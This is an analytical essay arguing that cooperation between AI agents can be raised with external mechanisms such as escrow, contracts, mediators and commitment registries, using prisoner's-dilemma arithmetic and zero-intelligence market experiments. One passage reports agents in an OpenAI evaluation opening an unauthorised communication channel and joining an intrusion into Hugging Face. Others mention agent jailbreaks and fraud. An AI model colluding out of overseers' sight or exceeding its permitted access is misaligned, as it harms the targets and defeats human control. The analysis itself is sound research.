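# Raising cooperation between AI agents with protocols and institutions outside the model

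## Why capable agents fail to cooperate, and what can be built around them

An AI agent is an AI model together with the memory, tools and software that let it act for a person or organisation, called its principal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct contact with the world, since an agent fills in a booking form itself while a chatbot only tells its user how. Unlike ordinary software, agents can also work from instructions that leave out many details.

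Agents with different principals may buy services from one another, divide up work and negotiate agreements. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, points out that the operator of the platform where they meet may have little control over their goals. Even if every agent is very good at its job, all the principals can end up worse off than they needed to be. One response is to change the models. Another is to leave the models unchanged and build around them the kinds of mechanisms that let human strangers do business, such as contracts, escrow accounts, proof of identity and ways to settle disputes.

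### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose, at the same moment and once only, whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation between language models, use these payoffs:

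| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A dataset swap between two firms' agents can produce these numbers. Each agent starts with 1 unit of value. Preparing a proper dataset uses up 1 unit of the sender's value and gives the receiver 2, while sending junk changes neither agent's value. If both send real data, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If both send junk, each keeps its original 1. If only one sends real data, it ends with 0 and its partner ends with 3.

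If B sends real data, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B sends junk, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets A 1 more unit in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. In game theory terms, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, even though they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone switches to cooperating, its payoff drops from 1 to 0, and the same is true for B. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. Here, the only equilibrium gives both players less than mutual cooperation would.

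This reasoning contains no mistake, so more intelligence does not fix the failure to cooperate. A sharper reasoner finds the dominant choice sooner. Tewolde argues that such failures do not come merely from insufficient reasoning, and recent language models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. Talk does not fix the problem either, because A can send B a message promising real data, but the message does not change the payoffs in any of the table's four cells.

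The problem also appears in two other games from Tewolde and colleagues. In their trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, and a trustee decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the trustee shares, each gets 10. If the trustee keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the investor holds back, both get 4 when the trustee had planned to keep everything, and the investor gets 6 and the trustee 2 when it had planned to share. Only the trustee is always tempted to defect, because it gets more by keeping everything whether the investor invests (20 against 10) or holds back (4 against 2). The investor would invest if it expected the trustee to share, but it can work out that the trustee won't, so it holds back and both get 4 instead of 10. Much ordinary commerce works this way, since somebody usually has to pay or deliver first.

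Their public goods game has three players. Each holds 1 unit and may put it into a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three. Everyone ends with 1.5 if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only half of its own contribution, so each player does best by keeping its unit and sharing in what the others contribute.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen with deployed systems. On a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, three competing reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand. The evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to eat out. The scenario is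 invented and shouldn't be treated as evidence, but it illustrates a failure in which every system works as its designers intended, so engineers have no faulty component to repair.

### What two capable agents may lack

Human strangers who face the same payoffs often still trade. They can sign binding contracts, they can usually find out something about the other party, and they can seek a remedy if the deal goes wrong. Two AI agents may be unable to do any of these things.

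Chan and colleagues describe the inability to commit credibly as a key reason why rational parties sometimes miss cooperative outcomes. In the trust game, a single binding promise from the trustee would be enough, because the investor could then rely on a share of the returns and would gain by investing. In the prisoner's dilemma, one unconditional promise is not enough. If A binds itself to cooperate no matter what, B's best reply is to defect and collect 3. A needs a conditional commitment, one that holds only if B makes a matching one. A can easily write such a commitment, but B has no reason to believe it. Building the commitment into the agent itself doesn't help much either, since, as Chan and colleagues note, a user who dislikes where the commitment leads could shut the agent down.

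Knowledge of the other party matters most where one side has to go first. Suppose the investor in the trust game thinks there is a probability *q* that the trustee will share. Investing brings 10*q* on average, and holding back brings 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which is 4 + 2*q*. Investing is the better bet only when *q* is above one half. An investor that knows nothing about its partner may well put the figure lower and refuse a perfectly honest trustee. Learning the name of the underlying model would not settle the matter, because one model can run as many separate instances, each with its own user, memory and tools, and two instances of the same model can behave quite differently. (In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, knowing the partner changes nothing by itself, since defecting is better against saints and cheats alike. Identity matters there because it allows agents to choose partners, remember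 them, and find them again later.)

To get redress, a victim first has to find the defector again. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma never gains more than 1 unit, so a penalty averaging more than 1 unit per defection would remove the temptation. But an AI agent is not a legal entity, so the victim of a bad swap cannot sue the software and has to trace a person or company behind it, who may be hard to identify. Victims therefore lack redress partly because they don't know who is responsible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes both information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust among seven factors that raise the risks from many interacting AI systems.

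Competition can spread cooperation if users drop agents that cheat, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that such selection works only under certain conditions. The parties must meet repeatedly and be able to identify each other, reputation and punishment must work, and selection must act before the damage piles up. AI deployment often fails to meet these conditions. Agents deal with one another anonymously or through intermediaries, and an operator can retrain a system or deploy it through a shell that hides who is accountable. Trivedi and colleagues mention one experiment in which competition between groups did lead language-model agents to cooperate, but they note that it had repeated play, identifiable partners and fixed rules from the start. Their argument seems fair, and it suggests that the missing conditions should be supplied on purpose.

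### Agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues use the term *agent infrastructure* for shared protocols and technical systems that lie outside the agents themselves and whose purpose is to shape how agents deal with their environments and what effects they have on them. An agent's environment includes the websites and tools it uses, the people and other agents it deals with, and existing legal and economic institutions. The definition excludes the memory systems and cloud computing that an agent needs to run. It also excludes laws, although infrastructure can make laws easier to apply. Some agent infrastructure would be new, and some would connect agents to services that people already have, such as escrow companies.

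Chan and colleagues contrast infrastructure with system-level interventions, which change the agent itself. These include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), prompting, and filtering the data from which a model learns. They draw a comparison with road safety, where driver training is a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure. A traffic light lets two drivers who have never met cross the same junction safely, and whoever installed it did not need to know whether either of them was patient or kind. It works only for drivers who can recognise a red light and have some reason to stop at it. Chan and colleagues describe the two approaches as often complementary.

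They divide agent infrastructure by function:

- **Attribution** ties actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties. An example is identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or organisation that can answer for them, much as number plates and vehicle registries link cars to drivers.
- **Interaction** infrastructure shapes how agents deal with their counterparties. Commitment devices belong here, meaning anything that makes a promise binding so that others can rely on it. In escrow, for instance, a third party holds the payment and releases it only when the agreed conditions are met.
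- **Response** infrastructure detects harmful actions and remedies them. An example is a rollback, which voids or undoes something an agent has done, as a bank can void a fraudulent transaction.

These functions match fairly well what the two agents were missing. Chan and colleagues consider commitment devices and communication protocols the most important tools against failures of cooperation, and rollbacks most useful against misuse and misalignment. This perhaps understates how much rollbacks help cooperation, since the prospect of a remedy can make a trade worth entering. In an example from the same paper, two users let their agents trade on the condition that the transaction will be reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other (manipulated it into ignoring its safeguards).

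In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan gives a further reason to work on an agent's surroundings. Training may not carry over to situations that developers did not foresee, and competing companies may release agents before they are safe enough. But an agent that sets out to defraud someone still has to contact the victim and get money moved. If everyone it needs for this refuses to deal with it, the fraud fails. Chan calls this a backup plan in case alignment, the effort to make agents behave as intended, falls short. The plan depends on those refusals, and he treats enforcement as an open question.

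### Why not just train models to cooperate?

Researchers have tried to make models themselves more cooperative by prompting them to adopt a prosocial persona or fine-tuning them towards moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues object that this depends on users and model providers choosing to do it. The models' cooperativeness may also weaken under pressure to earn more. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, and a principal whose agent repeatedly gets 0 has a strong reason to switch to a different one.

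A separate worry is what else a model would learn along the way. It comes from the idea of differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought it close to impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be completely effective. But people have some influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he argued that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Work that advances attack and defence equally is mostly neutral for security.

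In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) later developed the idea into a general approach to innovation policy. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach. It requires the ability to anticipate what a technology will do and to affect its timing. They conclude, with probably appropriate modesty, that both are sometimes possible.

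Many of the skills that help agents cooperate are also useful for other purposes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes several. An agent that understands what its partner wants can more easily find a deal that suits both, but it can also more easily find the partner's weak points. To communicate well when interests partly conflict, an agent must learn to send messages that others take as honest, which also helps it deceive them. The ability to commit makes both promises and threats credible. A model trained to cooperate might therefore become a better negotiator, planner or deceiver. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach cooperation, in which case it could be hard to train cooperative skill without also training coercive skill.

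Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be beneficial on balance. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, just as two chess players who both train harder end up roughly where they were relative to each other. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. The claim that coercive gains cancel out is the weak spot, because it requires the gains to be spread widely. If one principal had a much better negotiator than anyone else, little of that advantage would cancel out. Dafoe and colleagues also admit that the claim fits coercion that transfers wealth better than coercion that destroys it.

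The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, has built this worry into its mission. In its seminar series *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should favour skills that reliably improve social welfare over those that are dangerously dual-use, an approach they called "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". It is less clear whether anyone can do this. In its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation invites work on how far such selective development is possible. It also distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). In principle, one could train only the propensity and get a model that is more willing to cooperate but no more skilled. That would ease the dual-use worry, but the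 model would then be in the position of the willing cooperator who meets a defector and gets 0.

Trusted mediators, reputation systems and multi-party contracts are among the advances that Dafoe and colleagues suggest might favour cooperation over coercion, and none of these is a skill of an agent. Agent infrastructure is a similar approach, proposed as a way around the dual-use problem. It would change what agents can promise, check and recover when they deal with each other, without training models to negotiate, plan or persuade better.

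## The argument that cooperation can rise while models stay the same

The argument for building around models instead of retraining them has five premises:

1. Many failures of cooperation between capable agents come from missing commitment, information or redress, not from missing skill.
2. Mechanisms outside the agents can supply what is missing.
3. Supplying it changes no model.
4. So cooperation can rise with no gain in model capability.
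5. So someone who wants cooperation to advance ahead of general capability should favour this work.

Premise 4 follows fairly easily from the first three, since it is only the claim that cooperation *can* rise. Premise 5 is practical advice, and the other four premises don't give it enough support.

### Missing means or missing skill

The prisoner's dilemma supports premise 1 about as well as a toy game can, since both players end up worse off than if they had cooperated, though neither makes a mistake. Trivedi and colleagues make the point more generally, treating cooperation as a property of the equilibrium that several parties reach together rather than another capability to scale up.

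However, a skilled agent can sometimes create the missing means itself. A good negotiator might split the dataset swap into twenty small instalments, so that neither side risks much on the other's honesty. A good investigator might discover that its partner has a history of sending junk. Skill also matters once a mechanism exists, because an agent that misreads the terms of an escrow account won't benefit from it. Some failures that look like missing commitment may therefore be partly failures of skill. Experiments that put weaker and stronger models under the same rules can show how much skill contributes, and CoopEval is the obvious place to look for them.

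Another objection to premise 2 is that participants learn to get round the rules. Trivedi and colleagues note that incentive structures erode as participants adapt, so institutions must update or stop working. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, gives an example from scientific publishing. A journal for AI research agents could require their operators to earn credits by reviewing other papers before they submit their own. That would stop free-riding, but it would also reward superficial reviews and collusion. A high rate of cooperation in a laboratory test where no agent tries to cheat does little to answer this objection. Answering it requires evidence of how well identity checks and dispute resolution hold up against agents trying to get round them.

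### The fixed-model comparison

A fixed-model comparison is an experiment that keeps the models the same and changes only the rules under which they interact. For example, a researcher could have two copies of one model play the dataset swap, first as it stands and then with an escrow service that holds each dataset until both have arrived and neither is junk. If cooperation rises, the model evidently already had enough skill, and the escrow service supplied something that was missing. That supports premises 1 and 2 together, at least for that game and that model.

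A failure to cooperate is harder to interpret. Perhaps the escrow service doesn't remove the risk, or perhaps the agents couldn't work out how to use it. If a stronger model cooperates under the same rules, the weaker one probably lacked skill.

Such experiments are easy to confound. A mechanism with three rounds of negotiation gives the models extra time to think as well as a way to commit, so the plain game should include three rounds of talk too. A language model also learns about the mechanism from its prompt, and words like "trust" and "agreement" there may make it more cooperative whatever the mechanism does. Researchers can test for this by changing the numbers but not the wording. Defecting gains 1 unit in the prisoner's dilemma, so a self-interested agent should still defect if the fine is 0.5 units but cooperate if it is 1.5 units. If the agent cooperates equally often under both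 fines, the incentive did not cause its cooperation.

### Random traders in a double auction

In a striking experiment of this general kind, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that named prices at random.

Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he set up a course on program trading after the press blamed it for the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his, so he and Gode wrote a one-line strategy. A market of twelve copies captured around 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as when the students traded themselves at the keyboard. Gode and Sunder assumed their software was faulty and spent months looking for errors, but none of the many bugs they found changed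 the result.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the published design. Each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Buyers knew their own value for each unit and sellers knew their own cost, but no trader knew anyone else's figures. They traded through a continuous double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asks at any time. Each new bid must be higher than the current best bid, and each new ask lower than the current best ask. When a bid and an ask meet or cross, a trade takes place at the price of whichever came first, and the market cancels all other bids and asks.

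Gode and Sunder tested three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand. The first were graduate business students. The second were programs that picked a price from 1 to 200 at random, with every whole number equally likely, even if the trade would lose them money. The third were programs that also picked at random, but a buyer could not bid more than the unit was worth to it, and a seller could not ask less than its cost. Gode and Sunder called this rule a budget constraint. Neither kind of program remembered or learned anything.

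By Ladley's account, the business students and the constrained programs both came close to 99 percent allocative efficiency, which is the gains traders made divided by the largest gains possible. The unconstrained programs, which traded at random, reached about 90 percent or less. The budget rule therefore closed most of the gap between random trading and the students' performance.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example of how the rules do this. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The best outcome pairs 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5, for a total gain of 9 + 5 + 1 = 15, and leaves the other units unsold. Without the budget rule, the buyer at 2 might buy from the seller at 9, for a loss of 7. The budget rule prevents that, but it would still allow 10 to trade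 with 9, 8 with 7, 6 with 5, 4 with 3 and 2 with 1. Each trade would then gain only 1, for a total of 5, a third of the best outcome. The auction makes this unlikely because it gives priority to high bids and low asks. A buyer with a high value tends to make higher random bids, so it usually trades early and with a low-cost seller.

This is good evidence that rules can produce results that economists had attributed to traders' intelligence. It is weaker evidence about social dilemmas, because the simulated market carried out every trade automatically, like a perfect escrow service, and no buyer could take the goods and keep the money. The experiment shows how much unskilled traders can achieve when they cannot cheat. Those traders also acted at random, so they never looked for loopholes in the rules, which capable agents will do.

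### Where the result fails

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, disputed a second claim by Gode and Sunder, that prices in the constrained market converge to the theoretical equilibrium. They showed that the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that simple probability theory predicts how far. They argued that the original convergence result was therefore an artefact of the supply and demand curves Gode and Sunder had chosen. Cliff and Bruten then gave the traders a basic form of learning, which brought the results significantly closer to human data.

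Researchers still dispute whether random traders' prices converge to equilibrium. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites later work that found an error in the analysis behind Cliff and Bruten's critique, but it also includes an example in which the average price is 0.438 and the equilibrium is 0.52. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat deny that prices converge at all. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with constrained random traders and 1.70 with people. These findings don't overturn the efficiency figure, which matters more for cooperation. The price determines how two traders divide a gain, and a market can capture nearly all the possible gains even when its prices are erratic.

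*Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) found a more serious problem for efficiency. A double auction and a budget rule are not enough on their own to produce it. Gode and Sunder had also cancelled all other offers after each trade, which they described as a simplification. The 2008 paper tested markets of 200 constrained random traders with and without that rule. Mean efficiency was 91.0 percent with it and 49.7 percent without it, and the worst run with it (75.9 percent) beat the best run without it (68.4 percent). The rule matters so much because traders whose offers are cancelled can draw a new random price, whereas without it each trader has only one try.

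This result is encouraging for premise 2 because the traders were identical in both conditions, yet one rule nearly doubled what they achieved. It is also worrying because the market's designers had thought the rule unimportant, and anyone who copied the market without it would have lost half the gains. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* adds that learning raises efficiency sharply when the market leaves old offers standing and lowers it slightly when the market cancels them. Either a better rule or smarter traders could therefore repair the same shortfall, so it is hard to say which the original market lacked. Premise 1 should probably be read as a claim about which remedy is available, not about the single cause of a failure.

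Researchers also dispute whether the budget rule is a rule of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that a market has good reason to stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but no reason to stop them from bidding more than the goods are worth to them. To enforce the second limit, the organisers would have to question buyers about their values and confiscate any extra cash. They conclude that Gode and Sunder had built some rationality into the traders and mistaken it for market discipline. Tubaro likewise finds that the traders have more than zero intelligence. Sunder argues that the no-loss condition is so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the settlement rules that markets impose anyway.

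Gjerstad and Shachat seem to be right about human traders. But an AI agent has a principal, who can limit what it spends. A principal who values a dataset at 50 can load only 50 into the agent's account. The limit is then outside the agent, even though the market operator could never have set it.

### Three senses of capability

Premise 3 holds that supplying commitment, information or redress changes no model. Whether it also leaves *capability* unchanged depends on what the word covers.

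Model capability is what a model can do by itself, and training determines it. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because Chan and colleagues count only systems external to agents as agent infrastructure. A registry that retrained the agents using it would not qualify. The strongest objection is that infrastructure may lead developers to change their models later. Trivedi and colleagues describe how AI systems retrain and co-evolve in response to one another, and a developer whose agents use a commitment registry every day has good reason to train the next model to use it well. A comparison that holds the model fixed cannot detect this effect.

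An agent's effective capability is what it can achieve with the tools, rights and partners it has. An agent with access to escrow can buy from strangers it would otherwise have to refuse, so its effective capability has grown even though its model is the same.

Collective capability is what a population of agents can bring about together. In the dataset swap, two agents end with 2 units in total if both defect and 4 if both cooperate, so any mechanism that moves them from defection to cooperation doubles their joint result. A cooperation mechanism seems unlikely to succeed without raising collective capability on the task it is used for. It is an open question how far such gains extend to other tasks, including harmful ones.

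Törnberg's central argument is that agents under different rules may develop different collective capabilities even when their individual capabilities stay the same. He opens with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI discovered an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and achieved things that isolated agents were unlikely to manage. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, the incident had no comparison group, and the agents made up their own conventions instead of following designed rules.

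Törnberg proposes a larger-scale fixed-model comparison, in which researchers would take matched populations of agents, hold the models, tasks and resources roughly constant, and vary the institution. For example, some research agents might have to review papers to publish, while others reviewed voluntarily. He would measure collective capability, such as discoveries and corrected errors, separately from collective alignment, meaning whether the population keeps to the objectives and limits that people have set. An institution could easily improve one and damage the other. He has built a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, as an illustration, but he reports no results from such comparisons, so his claim about language-model agents is so far a plausible hypothesis. LiCalzi and colleagues measured the same effect in their auction experiments, though with much simpler traders.

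### Hard cases at the boundary

Premise 3 requires distinguishing what is inside an agent from what is outside it. A rough test is whether something added to an agent would still let it do more if it had nobody to deal with. If so, the addition has strengthened the agent itself. An addition that is useless without a counterparty counts as infrastructure.

*Shared memory* can count as infrastructure or as an improvement to the agents themselves. An agent's own memory system is not infrastructure, but a database that two agents write to might be. A list of agents that sent junk last month is a reputation record, useful only for choosing partners. A collection of working code makes every agent that reads it more capable, even when that agent works alone. One database could hold both, so the classification depends more on the contents than on the technology.

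*Tool access* is hard to classify because tools are part of an agent's environment and also part of what defines an agent instance. Giving an agent a new tool therefore changes the instance but not the model. An escrow tool passes the test because escrow is only needed for trading with others, while a tool for running code fails because an agent can use it alone. Payment tools pass because they need a counterparty, but they also let an agent buy computing power, data or expert help, so passing the test doesn't make an addition harmless.

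A mediator that is itself a language model adds another model to the system, even though the participants' models stay the same. If the mediator is more capable than the participants, cooperation may rise simply because it does their reasoning for them. A fair experiment would compare it with a mediator that follows a fixed rule, and would also let each participant consult the more capable model privately. If cooperation later improves because someone upgrades the mediator, the improvement comes from a gain in model capability, contrary to premise 4.

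*Instructions in a prompt* don't change a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), but Chan and colleagues classify prompting as an intervention on the agent. That seems right for an instruction such as "be cooperative". A notice that an escrow service exists is also text in a prompt, and in a single game an agent would respond the same way whether the notice was true or false. But if the service is real, an agent that ignores the notice still cannot collect the payment without delivering the goods.

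### From possible cooperation to a priority

The strongest objection to premise 4 is that mechanisms may do little until agents are already very capable. Chan and colleagues say that commitment devices are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements, and that work on infrastructure for more distant capabilities could wait. If so, cooperation and capability would tend to rise together. The premise still holds in a narrower form, because adding a mechanism can increase cooperation without further training when models are already skilled enough to use it. Testing the same mechanisms on weaker models would show how restrictive that condition is.

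Premise 5 is the most open to challenge. The step from "cooperation can rise without better models" to "this work favours cooperation over capability" fails if the work raises effective or collective capability just as much. Evidence on whether stronger agents take most of the gains is directly relevant here. Infrastructure could also speed the spread of agents, which people who hope for time to prepare may not welcome. Chan and colleagues expect that tying an agent's actions to a user would lower barriers to adoption, and they compare this with HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections, which made trillions of dollars of online commerce possible.

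The comparison with HTTPS raises another doubt, because if infrastructure is so valuable commercially, companies may build much of it without encouragement. An extra researcher would then change little. Premise 5 is strongest for mechanisms that benefit everyone but that no single company has reason to provide. Adoption also matters. Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs and communication protocols are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a single firm can benefit from rollbacks straight away.

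Trivedi and colleagues would object that the choice between models and institutions is too narrow. They want developers to change how they design AI, for instance by testing systems against counterparties that adapt to them, and to treat institutions as part of that design. An advocate of premise 5 can accept much of this, because better tests of models do not rule out better escrow. But the objection weakens the idea that outside mechanisms let developers keep training models exactly as before.

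## Escrow, contracts, mediators and commitment registries

With escrow deposits and payment contracts, an agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma loses more than the 1 unit it gains. Mediators and commitment registries make each agent's cooperation depend on the other's, so neither can take advantage of a cooperator.

### Escrow deposits

Suppose each agent in the dataset swap first hands a deposit of *d* units to an escrow service. The service returns the deposit if the agent sends real data and keeps it if the agent sends junk. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *d* by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − *d* by defecting. When *d* > 1, cooperating is the dominant choice because it is better in both cases. Honest agents get their deposits back and lose only the use of the money while the service holds it.

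The deposit has to exceed what a player can gain by defecting, which differs from game to game. In the trust game, only the trustee needs to make a deposit, but it must be more than 10 units, because keeping everything brings the trustee 20 units instead of 10. In the public goods game, a deposit of just over half a unit per player is enough.

All this assumes that the service always knows who defected. Suppose instead that it detects a defection with probability *q* and wrongly penalises a cooperator with probability *f*. If B cooperates, A now gets 2 − *fd* on average by cooperating and 3 − *qd* by defecting. The difference between the two is the same if B defects. Cooperation is therefore dominant when

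(*q* − *f*)*d* > 1.

If the service catches 90 percent of defectors and wrongly penalises 10 percent of cooperators, the deposit must exceed 1.25 units. If it catches 60 percent and wrongly penalises 40 percent, the deposit must exceed 5 units, five times what each agent brought to the swap. If it penalises both groups at the same rate, no deposit is large enough.

Large deposits also make the service's mistakes expensive, because two honest agents each lose *fd* on average to wrong penalties. With the accurate service and a deposit of 1.25, each loses 0.125 and keeps 1.875. With the inaccurate service and a deposit of 5, each loses 2 and keeps nothing, so they would do better to skip the escrow and earn 1 unit each by sending each other junk. In general, honest agents gain from joining only if *fd* < 1, while the deposit deters defection only if *d* > 1/(*q* − *f*). Some deposit satisfies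 both conditions only when *q* > 2*f*, which means the service must catch defectors more than twice as often as it penalises honest agents.

The service could avoid this loss by paying forfeited deposits to the other agent. Two honest agents would then gain as much from each other's wrong penalties as they lose from their own, and each would average 2 again. The minimum deposit would stay the same, because what A receives from B's penalties doesn't depend on A's choice. But each agent would profit whenever the service ruled against its partner, so it would have a reason to complain about good data, and somebody would have to settle the complaints.

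### Payment contracts

In a payment contract, a defector pays the other party directly. If both agents accept a contract with a payment of *t* = 1.5 units, the table becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 1.5, B gets 1.5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 1.5, B gets 1.5 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

For any *t*, if B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The payoff for mutual defection stays at 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperation is therefore dominant when *t* > 1. The contract only moves value between the agents, so the total in each cell is the same as before. But it requires something that both agents value and can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an object with sentimental value to its owner may be worth much less to the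 recipient.

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) found that letting each agent make its own binding offer, without asking the other to agree to anything, often fails to produce an efficient outcome. In their model, players simultaneously announce payments that depend on what everyone does, and then play the game. Every promise is enforceable, everyone knows all the payoffs, and contracting costs nothing. Economists often expect bargaining under these conditions to reach an efficient outcome, an idea that goes back to Ronald Coase.

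In their main example, two people can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3. Each person gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. An easy solution seems to be for each to promise the other 2 units for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other person does.

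But neither person wants to make that promise if the other is making it. One of them can instead offer to pay the other slightly more than 1 unit for each contribution, including those made by the person offering. This is just enough to get the other person to contribute, and it discourages the person who made the offer from contributing. Only one person then contributes, and the person who made the offer gets almost 3 instead of 2. Because each player uses side payments to their own advantage, they don't reach the efficient outcome.

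Tewolde and colleagues cite this work as showing that unilateral payments will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Jackson and Wilkie's conclusion is narrower, since they also give a prisoner's dilemma in which separate promises do support cooperation. The dataset swap is a borderline case. A could offer B slightly more than 1 unit for real data and then send junk. B would accept, and A would end with slightly less than 3 − 1 = 2, which is no improvement on mutual cooperation. But if a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, the same trick would leave A with almost 2.5, and separate promises could no longer support cooperation. Separate promises are therefore unreliable, because their success depends so heavily on the exact payoffs.

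Requiring both agents to accept the contract solves this problem if the contract also rules out further side offers. Jackson and Wilkie suggest exclusive contracts of this kind. A can then no longer replace the fair deal with its own offer, and its only alternative is no contract, which gives it 1. Each agent gains one unit by accepting the contract.

A third party with no stake in the game can also help. A can try to commit to cooperating by promising to pay B a large sum if A defects, but B can cancel that promise by offering to pay the same sum back. If A also promises the sum to an outsider, B would have to refund both payments while receiving only one, so A's commitment holds. Jackson and Wilkie compare this to placing deposits in escrow. With such a third party, two players can support any efficient outcome that leaves neither worse off than an equilibrium of the original game.

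### Mediators

A mediator is a third party to which agents may delegate their choice, and which acts by a rule published in advance. Tewolde and colleagues trace the idea to the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, and compare it to drivers who let a navigation system choose their route. For the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Either agent may still act for itself. A's payoffs are then:

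| | B delegates | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is always better than cooperating directly. It is never worse than defecting directly, and is better by 1 unit if B delegates, so in game theory terms it weakly dominates both alternatives. A defector can no longer get 3 from a partner that delegated, because the mediator defects too.

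This arrangement needs no deposits or payments, and nobody has to detect defection afterwards because the mediator carries out the choice itself. In the dataset swap, the mediator must therefore hold both datasets and be able to send them. Tewolde and colleagues note that defection remains dominant when a third party only recommends what each agent should do.

The agents also have to trust the mediator to follow its rule. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) warn that mediators may act strategically, and cite research showing that many standard auction designs stop working if the auctioneer can exploit what it learns from the bids. A mediator may therefore need a commitment device of its own.

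### Commitment registries

A commitment registry is a public record in which agents post binding promises for anyone to check. A registry for the dataset swap could work in four steps:

1. **Posting.** A publishes a signed promise with an expiry date and cannot withdraw it before then. A promise that A could delete after receiving B's data would be worthless.
2. **Conditioning.** The promise specifies what B must have posted before A has to do anything, such as a matching promise to send real data.
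3. **Checking.** B confirms that the entry binds an identifiable principal, that its conditions are clear, and that it doesn't conflict with anything else A has promised.
4. **Enforcing.** Once both promises are in force, a deposit, a court or a piece of software makes each agent keep its word or pay for breaking it.

A commitment registry only records what agents intend to do, so it often depends on an escrow account or a contract for enforcement. The registry adds a way to make promises conditional on other promises, which is harder than it looks.

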